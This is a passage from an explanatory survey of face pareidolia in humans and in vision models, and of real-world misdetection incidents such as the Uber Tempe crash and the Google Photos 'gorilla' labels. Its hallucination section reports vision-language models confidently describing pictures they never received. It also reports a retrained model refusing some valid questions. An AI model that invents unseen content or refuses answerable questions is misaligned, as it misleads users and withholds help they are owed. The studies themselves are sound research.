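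The exact figure depends on assumptions that can't be quite right. The model rejects a face if any region contains a single stray mark, and people are surely more forgiving. It also treats all features as equally common and independent. The model's more useful prediction is that faces should be most frequent in patterns of medium complexity. A second model by Hamilton and colleagues, which compares the whole picture with a template of a face, makes the same prediction.

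Fourteen people looked at computer-generated noise that ranged from a few soft blobs to fine grain. Each person's set had ten images at each of nine levels of detail, and they saw every image three times, for a total of 270 presentations. They reported how many faces they saw in each image, from zero to nine, and could include animal faces. The number of faces reported peaked at a filter width of 16, which removes most patterns finer than about 16 light-and-dark cycles across the image. The peak was at or near this level for everyone, including those who saw few faces overall. People took nearly as long over the finest noise as over coarser images, so they hadn't given up looking.

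The versions of RetinaFace with further training also found the most faces in noise of medium complexity, when Hamilton and colleagues counted every box with a confidence above 10%. So did the much older Viola–Jones detector, in an appendix test. This match is fairly easy to achieve, because almost any system that looks for a few parts in a certain arrangement would find little in a blur or in fine grain. The comparison also uses average counts at each level of detail, so two observers could have the same peak while seeing faces in entirely different images.

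### Training on faces and objects together

Gupta and Dobs suspected that people see faces in things because the visual system has to both tell individual people apart and sort objects into kinds. They tested this with five neural networks of the same design, each trained on a different mix of tasks. The face pictures showed 1,714 people, and the object pictures came from 423 ImageNet categories. Some networks had to identify each person or name each kind of object. Others only had to learn that a picture showed a face, or that it showed an object. None of the networks was trained on illusory faces.

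Gupta and Dobs then tested which parts of the 32 illusory faces from the MEG study made each network more likely to choose "face". They gave every network a new final step that chose between "face" and "object", covered small patches of each picture in turn, and recorded how the result changed. The last column of the table gives the share of the eye area that counted towards "face".

| Training tasks | Peak correlation with brain recordings | Eye area supporting "face" |
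|---|---|---|
| Identify people and name objects | 0.13 | 72% |
| Name objects only | 0.14 | 42% |
| Name objects and detect faces | 0.13 | 52% |
| Identify people only | 0.08 | 46% |
| Identify people and detect objects | 0.07 | 48% |

Earlier research had found that the "eyes" matter most to people looking at illusory faces. Of the five networks, only the one trained both to identify people and to name objects relied on them. In the other four, the eye area supported "object" about as much as "face", or more. Gupta and Dobs conclude that a network must be trained on both tasks to focus on face-like features as people do.

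That is a strong conclusion to draw from one network per mix of tasks. Three of the other networks relied on the "mouth", where 63% to 65% of the area supported "face" and 30% to 37% supported "object", so they were using part of the face, though not the part that matters most to people. Relying on eyes also doesn't always require this training. The Viola–Jones detector, which learned neither to identify people nor to name objects, usually misses a real face if something covers the eyes. The percentages show only which parts of a picture push a network towards "face", not how often the network chooses it.

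The comparison with the brain is weaker still. For each pair of the 96 photographs, Gupta and Dobs measured how different the network's features were and how different the MEG recordings were, and correlated the two sets of differences. The highest correlation they found was 0.14, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation in the recordings. MEG recordings are noisy, so even a perfect model would fall well short of 1. But the network trained only to name objects matched the recordings best, and adding face identification did not improve the match, contrary to what Gupta and Dobs had expected.

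These correlations also cover all 96 photographs, including the human faces and ordinary objects. When Gupta and Dobs isolated the part that came from illusory faces resembling real ones, the network trained on both tasks explained 0.21% of the variation, and the network trained only to name objects explained 0.18%. A difference that small is little reason to prefer one account of human vision to another. Most of the evidence for their hypothesis comes from the result about eyes.

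Their networks may help explain RetinaFace's behaviour. The network trained only to identify people clearly grouped objects with illusory faces with other objects. The one trained to name objects and detect faces represented them as closer to real faces in nearly all of its layers. RetinaFace was trained in a broadly similar way, first to classify ImageNet photographs and then to detect faces, yet it detects almost no illusory faces. Its features may capture some of the resemblance, with the final scoring step then rejecting it. That would fit the finding that its rare detections favour the objects people find most face-like, but nobody in these experiments examined RetinaFace's internal representations to check.

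### Do a detector's false faces fool people?

Faces in Things starts from images in which a person saw a face. In *Faces in Places*, 't Hart, Abresch and Einhäuser (2011) started instead from a detector's mistakes. They ran the Viola–Jones detector on videos filmed from the point of view of someone walking around. From its output they took 50 real faces, 50 false positives and 50 similar patches that it had correctly rejected. They flashed two patches side by side for 20 milliseconds and asked eight people to look towards the face.

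When a false positive appeared beside a rejected patch, people looked towards the false positive 55.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. All eight people did so more than half the time. When a real face appeared beside a rejected patch, they looked towards the face only 77.4% of the time, because the flashes were so short. Measured as the increase over chance, a false positive had about a fifth of the effect of a real face. Turning the false positives on their side made them less misleading, which suggests that people were misled by their arrangement of light and dark.

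The effect disappeared when another eight people answered by pressing a button. They chose the false positive 51.8% of the time, which 't Hart and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. The researchers suggest that people use simple features like those of the Viola–Jones detector for a first, automatic glance and other information after that. They say nobody would mistake any of the false positives for a real face after a longer look.

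This doesn't show that the false positives looked nothing like faces, since nobody mistakes a socket for a real face either. When 't Hart and colleagues averaged all 50, faint eyes, a nose and a mouth appeared. Some of the patches would probably have looked like faces to anyone with time to search for one. Still, their pull was slight and vanished with a button press, whereas the faces in Faces in Things are vivid, and the annotator found most of them easy to spot.

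The false faces that detectors find and the illusory faces that people see therefore seem to fall largely on different images, with some overlap where an object looks especially human. For current detectors, the training pictures are probably a large part of the reason. RetinaFace was trained on many blurred faces, which makes it more likely to accept vague patches. The illusory faces that people collect are usually on a recognisable object in a clear photograph, with plenty of detail to show that it isn't a person.

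## When a vision-language model calls an object human, is it responding to a face?

RetinaFace detects a face in very few of the objects in the Faces in Things dataset, yet some vision-language models label about half of the same objects "human". These models may be responding to faces that RetinaFace doesn't detect, or they may answer "human" to almost any picture. Chen and colleagues tried to distinguish between these explanations by removing the face from each picture and asking the models again.

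### Removing the face

Six models sorted 4,522 illusory faces, cropped from the dataset's images, into five categories: human, animal, cartoon, alien or other. The dataset's annotator had judged that 3,408 of these faces looked like something other than a human, so a model that labels one of them "human" disagrees with the annotator.

For 400 of these 3,408 crops, the researchers made three controls from the same photograph. One is a square of background with no face in it. Another is the crop itself, cut into 64 tiles and shuffled, which keeps the colours and textures but no longer has eyes above a mouth. The last is a flat patch of the crop's average colour. Chen and colleagues then calculated what they call pareidolic selectivity, separately for each control:

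selectivity = share of face crops labelled "human" − share of controls labelled "human"

A positive value means the model answers "human" more often when the face is there. A value near zero means the face makes no difference, and a negative value means removing it makes "human" more likely.

LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM generate text, so they received a question that listed the categories and asked for one of the names. Two versions of CLIP chose among short texts, one for each category. The sixth model, a vision transformer (ViT), learned from labelled ImageNet photographs and takes no text. For this model, the researchers averaged its features over the dataset's examples of each category and assigned each picture to the nearest average. The main wording described the categories as kinds of face ("a human face", "an animal face" and so on), with "none of the above" for "other". These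 are the shares of pictures that each model labelled "human":

| Model | Face crop | Background | Shuffled | Average colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 59.0% | 12.2% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 51.2% | 51.5% | 59.0% | 100.0% |
| SmolVLM | 4.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP (smaller) | 18.8% | 28.2% | 86.0% | 31.0% |
| CLIP (larger) | 43.8% | 50.5% | 86.8% | 86.8% |
| ViT | 5.0% | 9.0% | 8.5% | 0.5% |

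LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL gave similar results on the face crops, and both labelled all 400 photographs of real faces "human". They differed only on the controls. LLaVA-1.5's selectivity is 47 points against backgrounds, 34 against shuffled crops and 59 against flat colour, while Qwen2-VL's is about 0, −8 and −49. Like Qwen2-VL, the detector YOLOv8 reported people about as often on backgrounds as on face crops.

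The forced choice among five labels can't fully explain Qwen2-VL's answers. When Chen and colleagues asked it to describe 20 of the flat patches in a few words, it described a person every time, typically "a person standing in a room with a white wall and a window". LLaVA-1.5 described a wall, and SmolVLM a solid colour. Qwen2-VL described the same person when it received no picture.

The image still affects Qwen2-VL's answers. The model labelled 75% of the human-looking faces "human" and 51% of the others. It labels every flat patch "human", so the detail in a face crop can only change that answer to something else, and this happens less often when the face looks human.

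The smaller version of CLIP labelled 86% of the shuffled crops "human", but only 71% of photographs of real faces. The edges of the tiles don't explain this, because the model labelled heavily blurred crops "human" about as often, and those have no such edges.

SmolVLM comes closest to how people judge what is really there. It labelled 93% of the real faces "human" and hardly any of the objects. But it labelled nearly nine in ten of the illusory faces "other", including many in which a person sees an animal or a cartoon character, so it may be failing to detect the resemblance to a face, even though it rarely mistakes an object for a human.

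LLaVA-1.5's results are the best evidence of a response to the face, but the controls don't rule out another explanation. Shuffling a handbag destroys the handbag as well as the face on it, so some of the drop in "human" labels from 59% to 25% could come from losing a recognisable object of any kind. A stricter control would be a similar handbag without a face. Wardle and colleagues used this kind of control in their brain recordings, pairing face-like peppers with ordinary ones, but Chen and colleagues didn't. LLaVA-1.5 did label 72% of the human-looking faces "human", compared with 56% of the rest, which supports the view that it responds to the face.

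### Changing only the words

Chen and colleagues repeated the test on the same pictures with two other wordings. One gave only the five category names. The other added the sentence "This crop may contain a face-like pattern" and widened "human" to include human-like face patterns.

| Model | Wording | Face crop | Background | Shuffled | Average colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Names only | 11.0% | 16.8% | 5.8% | 12.0% |
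| LLaVA-1.5 | Kinds of face | 59.0% | 12.2% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Face-like patterns | 96.2% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | Names only | 8.8% | 8.5% | 10.5% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | Kinds of face | 51.2% | 51.5% | 59.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | Face-like patterns | 80.5% | 86.0% | 98.8% | 100.0% |

LLaVA-1.5 showed a strong preference for the face under only one of the three wordings. With names only, it labelled backgrounds "human" slightly more often than faces, and with the widest wording it labelled nearly everything "human". A wider category can reasonably include more of the face crops, because many of them contain a human-like pattern, but it can't reasonably include a flat grey square.

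When given only the category names, Qwen2-VL labelled no flat patches "human", but this apparent improvement may only reflect the order of the list. When Chen and colleagues asked the same question without a picture, the model chose whichever category came last, which was normally "other" but became "human" when they moved "human" to the end. Under the "kinds of face" wording, it answered "human" regardless of the word's position. SmolVLM was much more consistent, labelling between 4% and 6% of the face crops "human" under all three wordings.

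For CLIP, the description of "other" matters most. CLIP always returns the closest text, even if the match is poor, and no picture looks much like "none of the above". It therefore labels a shuffled piece of wood grain as one of the four kinds of face. Across the whole dataset, the smaller CLIP assigned only 0.5% of shuffled crops to "other".

The researchers then wrote four texts for each category and described "other" as things a picture could show, such as "a texture or pattern that is not a face" and "household objects without a face". The smaller CLIP now assigned 62% of shuffled crops and 98% of flat patches to "other". Both versions of CLIP labelled face crops "human" more often than any of the three controls, so their selectivity turned positive. Describing "other" simply as "not a face" did not have this effect, and 86% of the flat patches were labelled "human".

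The four-text version also changed the description of "human" to include "a human face-like pattern in objects". This phrase describes the face crops well, which may be why the smaller CLIP labelled 36% of them "human", up from 19%. For the larger CLIP, the better description of "other" seems to account for most of the change. Its "human" answers fell from 44% to 36% on face crops, but from 87% to 20% on shuffled ones.

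### Does "face" mean a human face?

Several models label faces as "human" even when people see them as animals or cartoons. Chen and colleagues suggest that this comes from how the models learn the word "face". In web captions, the word nearly always refers to a person's face, so a model that detects a face has in effect detected a human one.

CLIP allows a partial check because it turns texts into numbers whose similarity can be measured, with 1 meaning identical. In the larger CLIP, "a face" has a similarity of 0.92 to "a human face" and 0.87 to "an animal face", and is less similar still to the phrases for cartoon and alien faces. The gap is narrower in the smaller CLIP (0.95 and 0.92), which also labels fewer of the non-human faces "human".

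The ViT was not trained on captions, and it labelled fewer than 5% of the non-human faces "human". Chen and colleagues count this in favour of their explanation. The test is weak, though, because the ViT's "human" category was an average of examples from Faces in Things whose faces look human, and its "animal" category was an average of examples whose faces look like animals. The other models had only a few words to distinguish the categories. A fairer comparison would sort CLIP's picture features by the same kind of averages. If CLIP then no longer favoured "human", the words would be the likely cause of its bias.

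The explanation does not easily account for SmolVLM, which also learned from pictures with text but rarely labels these objects "human". The smaller CLIP also places "a face" closest to "a human face", yet it assigned most of the crops to "animal". The way captions use the word may contribute to the bias, but other parts of a model's training must be able to outweigh it.

Vision models trained without text can also produce patterns that aren't in the input. In *Modern Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Are Pareidolic*, Lin, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave white noise to networks trained only on images. In some of them, the features formed smooth waves or grid-like patterns across the image, although the noise had no such structure. The effect was strong in networks whose training included predicting the features of hidden patches from the visible ones, and it faded in the last layers of networks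 trained without that task. Waves are very different from a person in a white room, so this doesn't explain the "human" answers. But it suggests that training a network to fill in missing content can make it add content even when none is missing.

### Newer models and things that are not there

The models in this study are small or old by current standards. LLaVA-1.5 has 7 billion parameters, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM have about 2 billion each, and the whole experiment ran on a laptop. Apparently no one has yet run the same test, with illusory faces and controls, on the largest commercial models.

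The same is true of animals in clouds, since Horovicz and colleagues tested only CLIP and OneFormer. CLIP's failure to find any animals may also depend on the texts it could choose from. If one of them was "a cloud", CLIP had a concrete and correct alternative to the animals, which "none of the above" does not provide.

Larger, newer models also describe things that are absent, as Qwen2-VL did with its imaginary person. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?", and sent them to models without any picture. They counted how often a model described visual details without expressing doubt or noting that the picture was missing. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other leading models they tested did this more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions commonly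 used in evaluations, most did it 90% to 100% of the time.

Models may be unusually likely to mention people when asked about a picture they never received. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) describes asking several models whether such a picture showed a striped wall, a person's arm, a purple triangle or a building. GPT-5, o4-mini, Gemma 3 and Kimi K2 all chose the arm, while Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the wall. This evidence is only anecdotal because it comes from a single question.

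Hong and Quan (2026), in *To See or To Please*, tested how models respond when the picture is missing and when it lacks the thing in question. They used a black picture for the first case and an unrelated photograph for the second, with 1,000 ordinary questions about objects, positions and numbers. The table shows how often each model invented an answer about the black picture, and how often it said the unrelated photograph contained objects mentioned only in the question. The number in most of the model names is the size in billions of parameters.

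| Model | Black picture | Unrelated photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1.1% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 4.7% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.4% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.8% | 15.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 14.2% | 37.8% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 45.8% | 37.8% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 76.6% | 32.1% |
| Pixtral-12B | 91.0% | 54.2% |
| Molmo2-4B | 99.4% | 37.1% |

The Qwen3 models almost always declined to answer about a black picture, a large improvement on the previous generation. Hong and Quan suspect that a change in the later stages of training caused this. Size alone doesn't explain it, because the 90-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.2 invented answers more often (76%) than the 11-billion-parameter version (46%). On unrelated photographs, however, the Qwen3 models were no better overall than their predecessors. A picture of an electrical socket is more like an unrelated photograph than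 a black picture, since it contains plenty of visual detail but no person.

Standard tests can miss these differences. POPE, a common test of whether models report absent objects, asks yes-or-no questions about whether a photograph contains a named thing. All nine models answered between 79% and 89% of its questions correctly, including Molmo2-4B, which invented an answer for nearly every black picture. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) reports that two models' accuracy on POPE fell by only about 3% when three quarters of the picture's data was deleted before it reached their language part. The models might have been relying on the question, but the remaining quarter of the data might also have been enough to recognise most objects.

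### Why the picture loses to the question

In many of these failures, information about what is wrong with the picture is present inside the model. Hong and Quan trained a simple program to tell from a model's internal numbers whether the picture was black, and it was at least 99% accurate for all nine models. *NoLan* (2026) similarly reports that the part of LLaVA that processes pictures, a version of CLIP, could detect whether an object was there in cases where the full model gave the wrong answer. In the same paper, LLaVA-1.5 answered "seven" when shown a picture of Snow White with six dwarfs, the same answer it gave without the picture.

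Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, found the same problem with classic visual illusions. Models often answered correctly for the original illusion, then gave the same answer after the researchers had reversed the effect in a way that was obvious to people. As with the face crops, only the altered images showed that the models' answers didn't depend on the visual features they seemed to depend on.

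How much a model relies on a picture also depends on how clear the picture is. *Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) found that blurring pictures made the answers of eleven open models depend less on the picture and more on the model's expectations, whether those expectations were weak or strong. A flat patch of colour is about as blurred as a picture can get, so the finding fits Qwen2-VL's behaviour, though not SmolVLM's.

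Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to the way training scores answers. A model pays a penalty that grows as it gives the correct answer a lower probability. Let A be the answer, Q the question and V the picture. The lowest average penalty a model can reach is H(A | Q, V) if it uses the picture and H(A | Q) if it ignores it, where H measures the uncertainty that remains. The difference is the information that the picture adds once the question is known:

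H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

Suppose that the training data often includes the question "Is there a person here?" and that the answer is "yes" for 95% of the photographs. A model that ignores the image and always gives "yes" a probability of 95% has an average loss of 0.29 bits per question. A model that uses the image to give the correct answer a probability of 100% every time has a loss of zero. If only half of the photographs contained a person, the lowest average loss possible without using the image would be 1 bit. Using the image can therefore reduce the loss less than a third as much when 95% of the photographs contain a person as when half do.

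Ordinary training also includes no blank or mismatched pictures, so it never penalises any answer about them. Ahmed and colleagues propose that the model answers as if given the kind of picture that usually comes with the question. For a question about kinds of face, that would usually be a photograph of a person.

Their experiments support the part about missing examples. They tested ten open models on blank pictures, wrong pictures of the right kind (such as another chest X-ray) and wrong pictures of a different kind. The models answered as if the picture supported the question in 45% to 88% of cases, although human checks suggested that the automatic scoring overstates these rates. Instructing Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly doubled its rate from 45% to 90%.

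The researchers then trained this model further on different sets of examples. Training on ordinary, matching pictures raised the rate to 96%. Adding blank pictures, with a refusal as the correct answer, reduced the rate to zero for blank pictures but left it at 92% for both kinds of wrong picture. The overall rate fell to 6% only when the training included all three kinds. The model then also refused to answer 22% of questions about the right picture, up from 2%.

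## What have systems in use mistaken for people, animals and weapons?

In an experiment, researchers can change one thing in a picture and see whether the label changes. When a system in public use makes a mistake, outsiders usually learn only what it reported, what was there and what its owner says went wrong. News reports show that such errors happen, but not how often, because journalists don't report on the photographs a system labels correctly. In the reported cases, a wrong label is often only part of the problem. Sometimes the learned category contains things that no person would put there. In other cases the label is defensible, and the fault is in what the designers built on it or in how people responded.

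### A face on the side of a bus

In November 2018, a facial recognition camera in the Chinese city of Ningbo mistook an advertisement on the side of a bus for Dong Mingzhu, who chairs the appliance maker Gree Electric, and recorded Dong crossing the road on a red light (Tang, 2018). Shen reported in *Facial recognition camera catches top businesswoman "jaywalking"* that a public screen for shaming jaywalkers then displayed Dong's face with a line of text about the offence.

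The system identified the face correctly. Anyone who looked at the bus would also have said "that's Dong Mingzhu", as people do when they see a picture of someone. A face detector learns from photographs, in which a printed face and a living one can look almost the same. The system then mistakenly treated a face at the crossing as a person walking across it. A human observer would notice that this face had no legs below it and was moving with a bus.

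The police deleted the record and said they had upgraded the system to "reduce the false recognition rate", though Engadget (2018) found it unclear what they could have changed. A stricter threshold for matching faces would probably not have helped, because a large, well-lit portrait is likely to match better than a real pedestrian's face. Checking for a body below the face would have addressed the error more directly.

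### A woman with a bicycle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car that Uber had built from a Volvo hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct what its software had reported. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Its software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown.

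| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Along the next lane and standing still, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
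| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

An object's predicted path depended on its label. The software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and that an object labeled "other" would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. The sensors tracked the woman for more than five seconds, but the software repeatedly lost the evidence that she was moving steadily across the road.

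The label "bicycle" had some basis, because there was a bicycle. But the software never labelled her a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to her crossing where there was no crosswalk. The designers had made no allowance for people who do that. People count someone as a pedestrian wherever they cross. A driver who can't tell whether a distant shape is a cyclist or someone on foot can still see that it is a single object and that it is crossing the road.

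The wrong labels alone did not make the crash inevitable. Even with the software's limits on how hard the car could brake and how quickly the braking could build up, a car at that speed can stop in roughly 140 feet, and it was still about 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before impact. The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. After the delay, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because it was not designed to brake hard if doing so could no longer prevent a collision.

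Uber relied on a human operator to take over in such cases, but the operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber's system also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the car was driving itself. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.

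Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can't prevent a collision. It also made Volvo's braking available during self-driving and put a second operator in the car. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019). Correct identification would improve the labels themselves, while most of the other changes make wrong labels less dangerous but not less frequent.

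### Blocking the word "gorilla"

In 2015, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised, and one of its engineers, Yonatan Zunger, said there had also been problems with "people of all races being labelled as dogs", according to ANSA's *Google apologises for tagging black people as 'gorillas'* (2015).

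Here the error was in the learned category, since nobody's concept of a gorilla includes people. The label was also an old racist insult, which made the error far worse than most, though an accuracy score counts them all equally. In The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023), two former Google employees said that the training images had included too few photographs of Black people and that too few employees had tried the feature before its release. Their explanation is plausible, but Google has not published a test that would let anyone check it.

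Google stopped its Photos app from using the label "gorilla". For WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018), reporters uploaded 40,000 images, including many of animals. The app found pandas and poodles but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", and Google confirmed that it was blocking all four terms. Searches for "baboon" and "orangutan" still worked. When The New York Times tried 44 images in 2023, those two searches also failed, so Google had apparently extended the block. Of the primates the newspaper tried, the app found only lemurs. Apple's photo app behaved similarly, and Apple declined to comment.

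A Google spokesman said that the benefit of labelling apes "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Margaret Mitchell, who worked with the Photos team after the incident, also defended the decision, arguing that few people need to search for gorillas and that a repeat of the error would do serious damage. But the decision also prevents outsiders from seeing whether the underlying problem has gone away. In 2023, Google Lens, which searches the web using a photograph, did not name a gorilla, but the similar pictures it found were of other gorillas. Its features could evidently group gorillas together, although this doesn't show that they never place a person in that group.

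The 2023 test seems to be the latest published, so it's unclear whether Google has since restored the ape labels. The company still seems to block some words. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reports a user's complaint that a search for "cannabis" found nothing, while "hemp" brought up the expected pictures.

In 2021, a Facebook prompt asked people who had watched a video of Black men whether they wanted more "videos about primates", according to Michigan Public's *Facebook Apologizes After Its AI Labels Black Men As 'Primates'* (2021). The company called this a "clearly unacceptable error", as Inquirer Technology's *Facebook mistakenly labels black men ‘primates’* (2021) reports, and switched off the whole topic recommendation feature rather than just blocking a word.

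Blocking the names of apes doesn't stop a system from labeling people as other animals. PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025) describes a search for "dog" in Apple's app that returned a photograph of a late grandmother, born in Ghana, among the pictures of dogs. Kayser-Bril's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* describes an iPhone that filed some pictures of Black people under "Animal". A white colleague of Kayser-Bril's had seen the same label on pictures of her children. Individual complaints can't show whether the error is more common for Black people. That would require measuring error rates on many photographs of each group.

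### The same stump, all summer

Biologists who use wildlife cameras also correct a detector's errors, but they have many more pictures of the same place to help them. They fix a camera to a tree for months, and it takes pictures whenever something sets it off, often just sunlight or a moving branch. Many biologists then run MegaDetector, a free program that draws boxes around animals, people and vehicles without naming the species, so they can skip the empty pictures.

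Martin and DeWitt (2025), in *Streamlining camera trap image workflows with MegaDetector©*, tested a 2022 version of MegaDetector on 193,226 summer pictures from ten cameras in Ontario's forests. Government staff had already looked at every picture and found people or animals of interest in 12,530. At the lowest available confidence threshold, 0.005, MegaDetector missed only 179 of these, but it also drew at least one box in 107,662 (60%) of the other pictures. These boxes were often on stumps, foliage and boulders. Some contained real animals, because the researchers counted a picture as empty if it showed only species they weren't monitoring, such as small rodents. Only 2,120 pictures were of this kind.

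Three cameras that took mostly empty pictures had very different results at this threshold:

| Camera | Empty pictures | Empty pictures with a box | Share | False boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bennett Lake | 34,551 | 9,584 | 28% | 16,398 |
| Scalp Creek Road | 25,412 | 15,586 | 61% | 29,340 |
| Tunnel Lake | 24,997 | 19,719 | 79% | 53,721 |

Tunnel Lake seemed to have more stumps and foliage that MegaDetector mistook for animals. Because the camera doesn't move, a stump marked as an animal in one picture is likely to be marked again in the next. A few objects can therefore produce thousands of false positives, which makes the number of false positives a poor measure of how many different things the detector confuses with animals.

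MegaDetector's *postprocessing.repeat_detection_elimination* package uses this repetition by comparing all the boxes from one camera and grouping those that overlap almost completely. If a group has more boxes than a limit set by the user, the program saves a sample picture for a person to check, because an animal asleep in one spot could also produce many nearly identical boxes. The user can tell the program to ignore very large boxes, which often contain an animal that fills the picture. The person deletes the samples that show real animals, and a second program removes the remaining groups from the results.

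The filter cleans up the results without changing the learned category. MegaDetector would still box the stump in a new picture, because it examines each picture separately. The filter adds people's knowledge that animals rarely stay in exactly the same place for weeks, which a single picture can't show.

Martin and DeWitt found that raising the confidence threshold to 0.67 would remove most of the false boxes but miss 1,742 pictures with people or animals of interest, about 14%. Animals usually appear in several pictures in a row, and at least one of these tends to get a high score, so they also kept every picture taken within 15 minutes of a confident detection. This reduced the misses to 104 and still let them discard 83% of all the pictures. The right threshold also varies with the season. In a smaller test on pictures with snow, the detector found the same share of animals at a threshold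 of 0.16 as it did at 0.67 in summer.

According to Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions*, most MegaDetector users set a confidence threshold between 0.15 and 0.3 and accept some false positives on vegetation and patches of light. In outside tests of the 2022 version listed in the user guide, 93% to 99% of detections were correct, and the program found 90% to 99% of the animals. The developers consider a July 2025 version more accurate, but they warn users not to assume that results from one ecosystem will hold in another.

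Even if the detector worked equally well everywhere, its precision would depend on how common animals are. Suppose it finds every animal and draws a false box in 2% of empty pictures. At Bennett Lake, where only 264 of 34,815 pictures showed a person or an animal of interest, it would produce about 691 false alarms, and only 28% of the pictures with a box would be correct. At a camera where three quarters of the pictures contain animals, over 99% would be correct.

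### A bag of crisps and a cancelled alert

Guns are rare in schools, and someone has to act on a gun alert within minutes. On 20 October 2025, Omnilert, a program that searches security camera video for guns, raised an alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, over Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who had been holding a bag of Doritos after football practice. In Campus Security Today's *One Incident Shows How AI Still Isn’t the Perfect Solution* (2025), Allen says he had "two hands and one finger out" and was told that it looked like a gun.

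Particle News gives a timeline from the school district's records. Omnilert flagged the possible gun at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff cancelled the alert by 7:06. The principal reported it anyway at 7:17, and the police arrived at about 7:23. By then Allen had finished the crisps and put the bag in a pocket, according to Griffin (2025). Officers pointed guns at the teenager, then handcuffed and searched him.

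The program made the first mistake, and people caught it within two minutes. But the principal hadn't seen the cancellation, Particle News reports, and alerted the officer assigned to the school. The superintendent said the system had worked as designed, because it relies on people to verify each alert. That fairly describes the first two minutes, but a system that relies on human checks must also get their results to everyone who might act on an alert, which this one failed to do.

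It's harder to judge the program's mistake. Omnilert called the alert a false positive and blamed poor lighting, but it declined to release the image, so nobody outside can tell whether the bag and the pointing finger would have looked like a gun to most people or whether the error was as baffling as detecting a car in a patch of sea water. It would help to run a test like the one Chen and colleagues ran on illusory faces, filming the same pose in the same light without the bag to see whether the program still raises an alert.

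The district introduced yearly staff training and clearer steps for handling alerts after school hours. These changes may prevent another cancelled alert from reaching the police, but they don't affect what the program reports as a gun. *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) reported in November that Allen and three friends, whom officers had also handcuffed and searched, were suing. Their complaint names the school system, the police department, the school board, the principal, a school safety officer and the company behind Omnilert. It says the responding officers had not seen the cancellation either.

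On 7 November 2025, less than three weeks after the Kenwood alert, another false alarm from Omnilert sent police to Parkville High School in the same county, where they moved students and searched the building (Gwilliam, 2025, *AI alert system that mistook student's Doritos for a gun*). Two false alarms are not enough to calculate a rate, which would also require the number of cameras, how long they had been running and how many alerts staff had cancelled. The Kenwood alert would probably never have made the news if the principal had seen the cancellation.

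School security also misses real guns. In April 2024, a student in Dallas walked through metal detectors and shot a classmate later that day; school police blamed the lapse on "human error" (Education Week, 2026). Schachter, a school safety campaigner, writes about a camera system that missed a gun at Antioch High School in Nashville, which is now the subject of a lawsuit. A stricter threshold might have spared Allen, but it would also make misses like the one at Antioch more likely.

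## What does a network respond to when it names an object?

News reports of a mistake like the Kenwood alert rarely reveal what in the picture caused it. To find out what a network responds to, researchers can change the pictures, examine the numbers inside the network, or have a computer search for images that produce a chosen response.

### Shape against texture

Networks were usually thought to combine edges into parts and parts into an object's overall shape. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested the alternative that networks rely mostly on surface texture, such as fur. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the wrinkled grey skin of an elephant.

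People saw each image briefly and clicked one of 16 icons, for categories such as cat, elephant, bottle and clock. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer. Four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same images, and the researchers converted the networks' 1,000 labels into the 16 categories. All four networks had correctly classified the object and texture pictures used to make the mixtures, so they could recognise each cue on its own.

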